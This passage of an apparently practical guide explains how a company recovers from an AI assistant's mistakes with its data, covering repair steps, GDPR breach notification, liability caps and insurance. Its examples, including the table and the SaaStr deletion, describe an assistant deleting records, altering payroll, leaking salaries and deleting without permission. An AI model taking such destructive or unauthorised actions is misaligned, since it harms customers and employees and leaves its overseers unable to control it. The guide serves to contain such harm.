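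6. Look for accounts and settings left behind. These include new users, tokens, scheduled jobs, mail-forwarding rules and database triggers. Restoring the data doesn't remove most of them.
7. Reconcile later entries. List the orders, invoices and payments that used the wrong values, correct them, and tell the people they affect.

One person should handle the legal deadlines from the start, because they may pass before step 5. Someone should also repeat the comparison from step 4 after the repair, because a hurried repair can corrupt data too. The company should restore the assistant's access only after closing the route that led to the mistake. For the discounts, that could mean giving the assistant a function that accepts a buying group and rejects any change to more than 50 shops.

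### What nobody can undo

Restoring a backup changes only the distributor's own data. If the assistant has emailed one shop's discount to another shop, the distributor can ask the second shop to delete the message but can't confirm that it did. The distributor can replace a leaked password, but not a leaked contract or home address.

Recipients also make decisions based on the messages they were sent. A shop that received an invoice at 42 percent may have used it to set its own prices. The distributor can send a corrected invoice, but the shop then has both. Payments may be recoverable if the recipient cooperates.

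The only real protection is to stop the message before it is sent. If the ticket system holds each reply for ten minutes, a clerk who spots a mistake can still cancel it. The delay matters little for a returns query, and the distributor could make it longer for invoices.

### Duties to report

In the EU, a company may have to report an accident even if no outsider saw the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or disclosure of personal data. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), guidance from the European Data Protection Board, classifies accidental disclosure as a confidentiality breach, accidental alteration as an integrity breach, and accidental destruction as an availability breach. One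 incident can be all three. A breach doesn't require an attacker, because internal processing that violates security principles can count as a security incident.

The law covers only data about identifiable people, such as a customer contact's name or the discount given to a shop owner who is a sole trader. It doesn't cover stock levels.

The company must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. In the discount example, the 72 hours would run from the Wednesday until 10 a.m. on Saturday. If an outsider shows the company proof that they received a customer's data by mistake, the EDPB regards the company as aware from then on. A supplier that processes data for the company must report breaches to it.

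If the risk to people is likely to be high, the company must also tell them. The company should record every breach, even one that needs no notification, and the authority may ask to see these records. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

The guidelines illustrate the threshold with two outages. If a hospital can't reach critical patient data, even briefly, lives may be at risk. If a media company can't send its newsletter for several hours, its subscribers are unlikely to be at risk. The same reasoning suggests the following answers for the distributor, though its lawyer would need the details.

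| Incident | Kind of breach | Notify the authority? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant deletes customers' contact details, and IT restores them within an hour | Availability | Probably not |
| It changes bank details in payroll, and 30 employees go unpaid | Integrity and availability | Probably yes |
| It sends the salary spreadsheet to a customer | Confidentiality | Yes, and probably tell the employees |
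| It gives sole traders the wrong discount, and the distributor refunds them | Integrity | Probably not, if the sums are small |
| It deletes stock levels | None, because no personal data is involved | No |

Three days is often too short to establish everything, so the law lets a company send information in stages. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), a standard form adopted in June for public consultation, lets a company mark its first notice as "incomplete" and give estimated dates. It requires reasons for the delay if the notice is sent after 72 hours. Its list of incidents includes deleted data and mixed-up records, but its list of causes has no entry for AI, so an agent's mistake would probably go under "internal non malicious". The consultation was open until 5 August, and the EDPB planned to decide afterwards when authorities would start using the form.

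The rule may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only if a high risk is likely (LexBlog, 2025). EU governments agreed on a position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has one too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which Cornelißen expects around February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Until a new law takes effect, the 72-hour deadline and the lower risk threshold still apply.

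Contracts can add other duties. For example, a publisher that shares confidential terms may require notice of a leak even if it exposes no personal data.

### Who pays

The customer usually bears most of the loss. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both limit the supplier's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Terms change, so a company should read the version it signed.

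If the distributor pays €30 a month for each of 12 clerks, its annual fees are €4,320. At €24 an hour, that would just cover the 180 hours of re-entering orders after a full restore, leaving nothing for lost customers or legal advice. The cap is also only a maximum. The distributor would first have to show that the supplier was liable, which is difficult if its own password gave the assistant access to every table. Some of the evidence may be in the supplier's logs. Replit's offer of a refund after the SaaStr deletion was voluntary.

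Insurance may cover more, but a policy written for cyberattacks might not cover a mistake by an authorised assistant. Hinton's account of the insurer AXA XL's scenarios suggests that different AI failures fall under different policies. The distributor should describe the discount case and an accidental deletion to its insurer, and ask it to state in writing which policy would pay to restore data, correct invoices and notify customers.

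Hua and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which the supplier deposits money and promises, for example, that its agent will never delete anything without permission. If the records show a violation, the customer receives a fixed payment. In tests, the system detected a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8 percent when the harness recorded permissions and actions as structured data. It also wrongly reported violations in about 7 percent of cases, so it is still a research design. Structured records would also help in an ordinary dispute. Before signing, the distributor should ask the supplier what it logs, how long it keeps the logs, and whether customers can download a copy.
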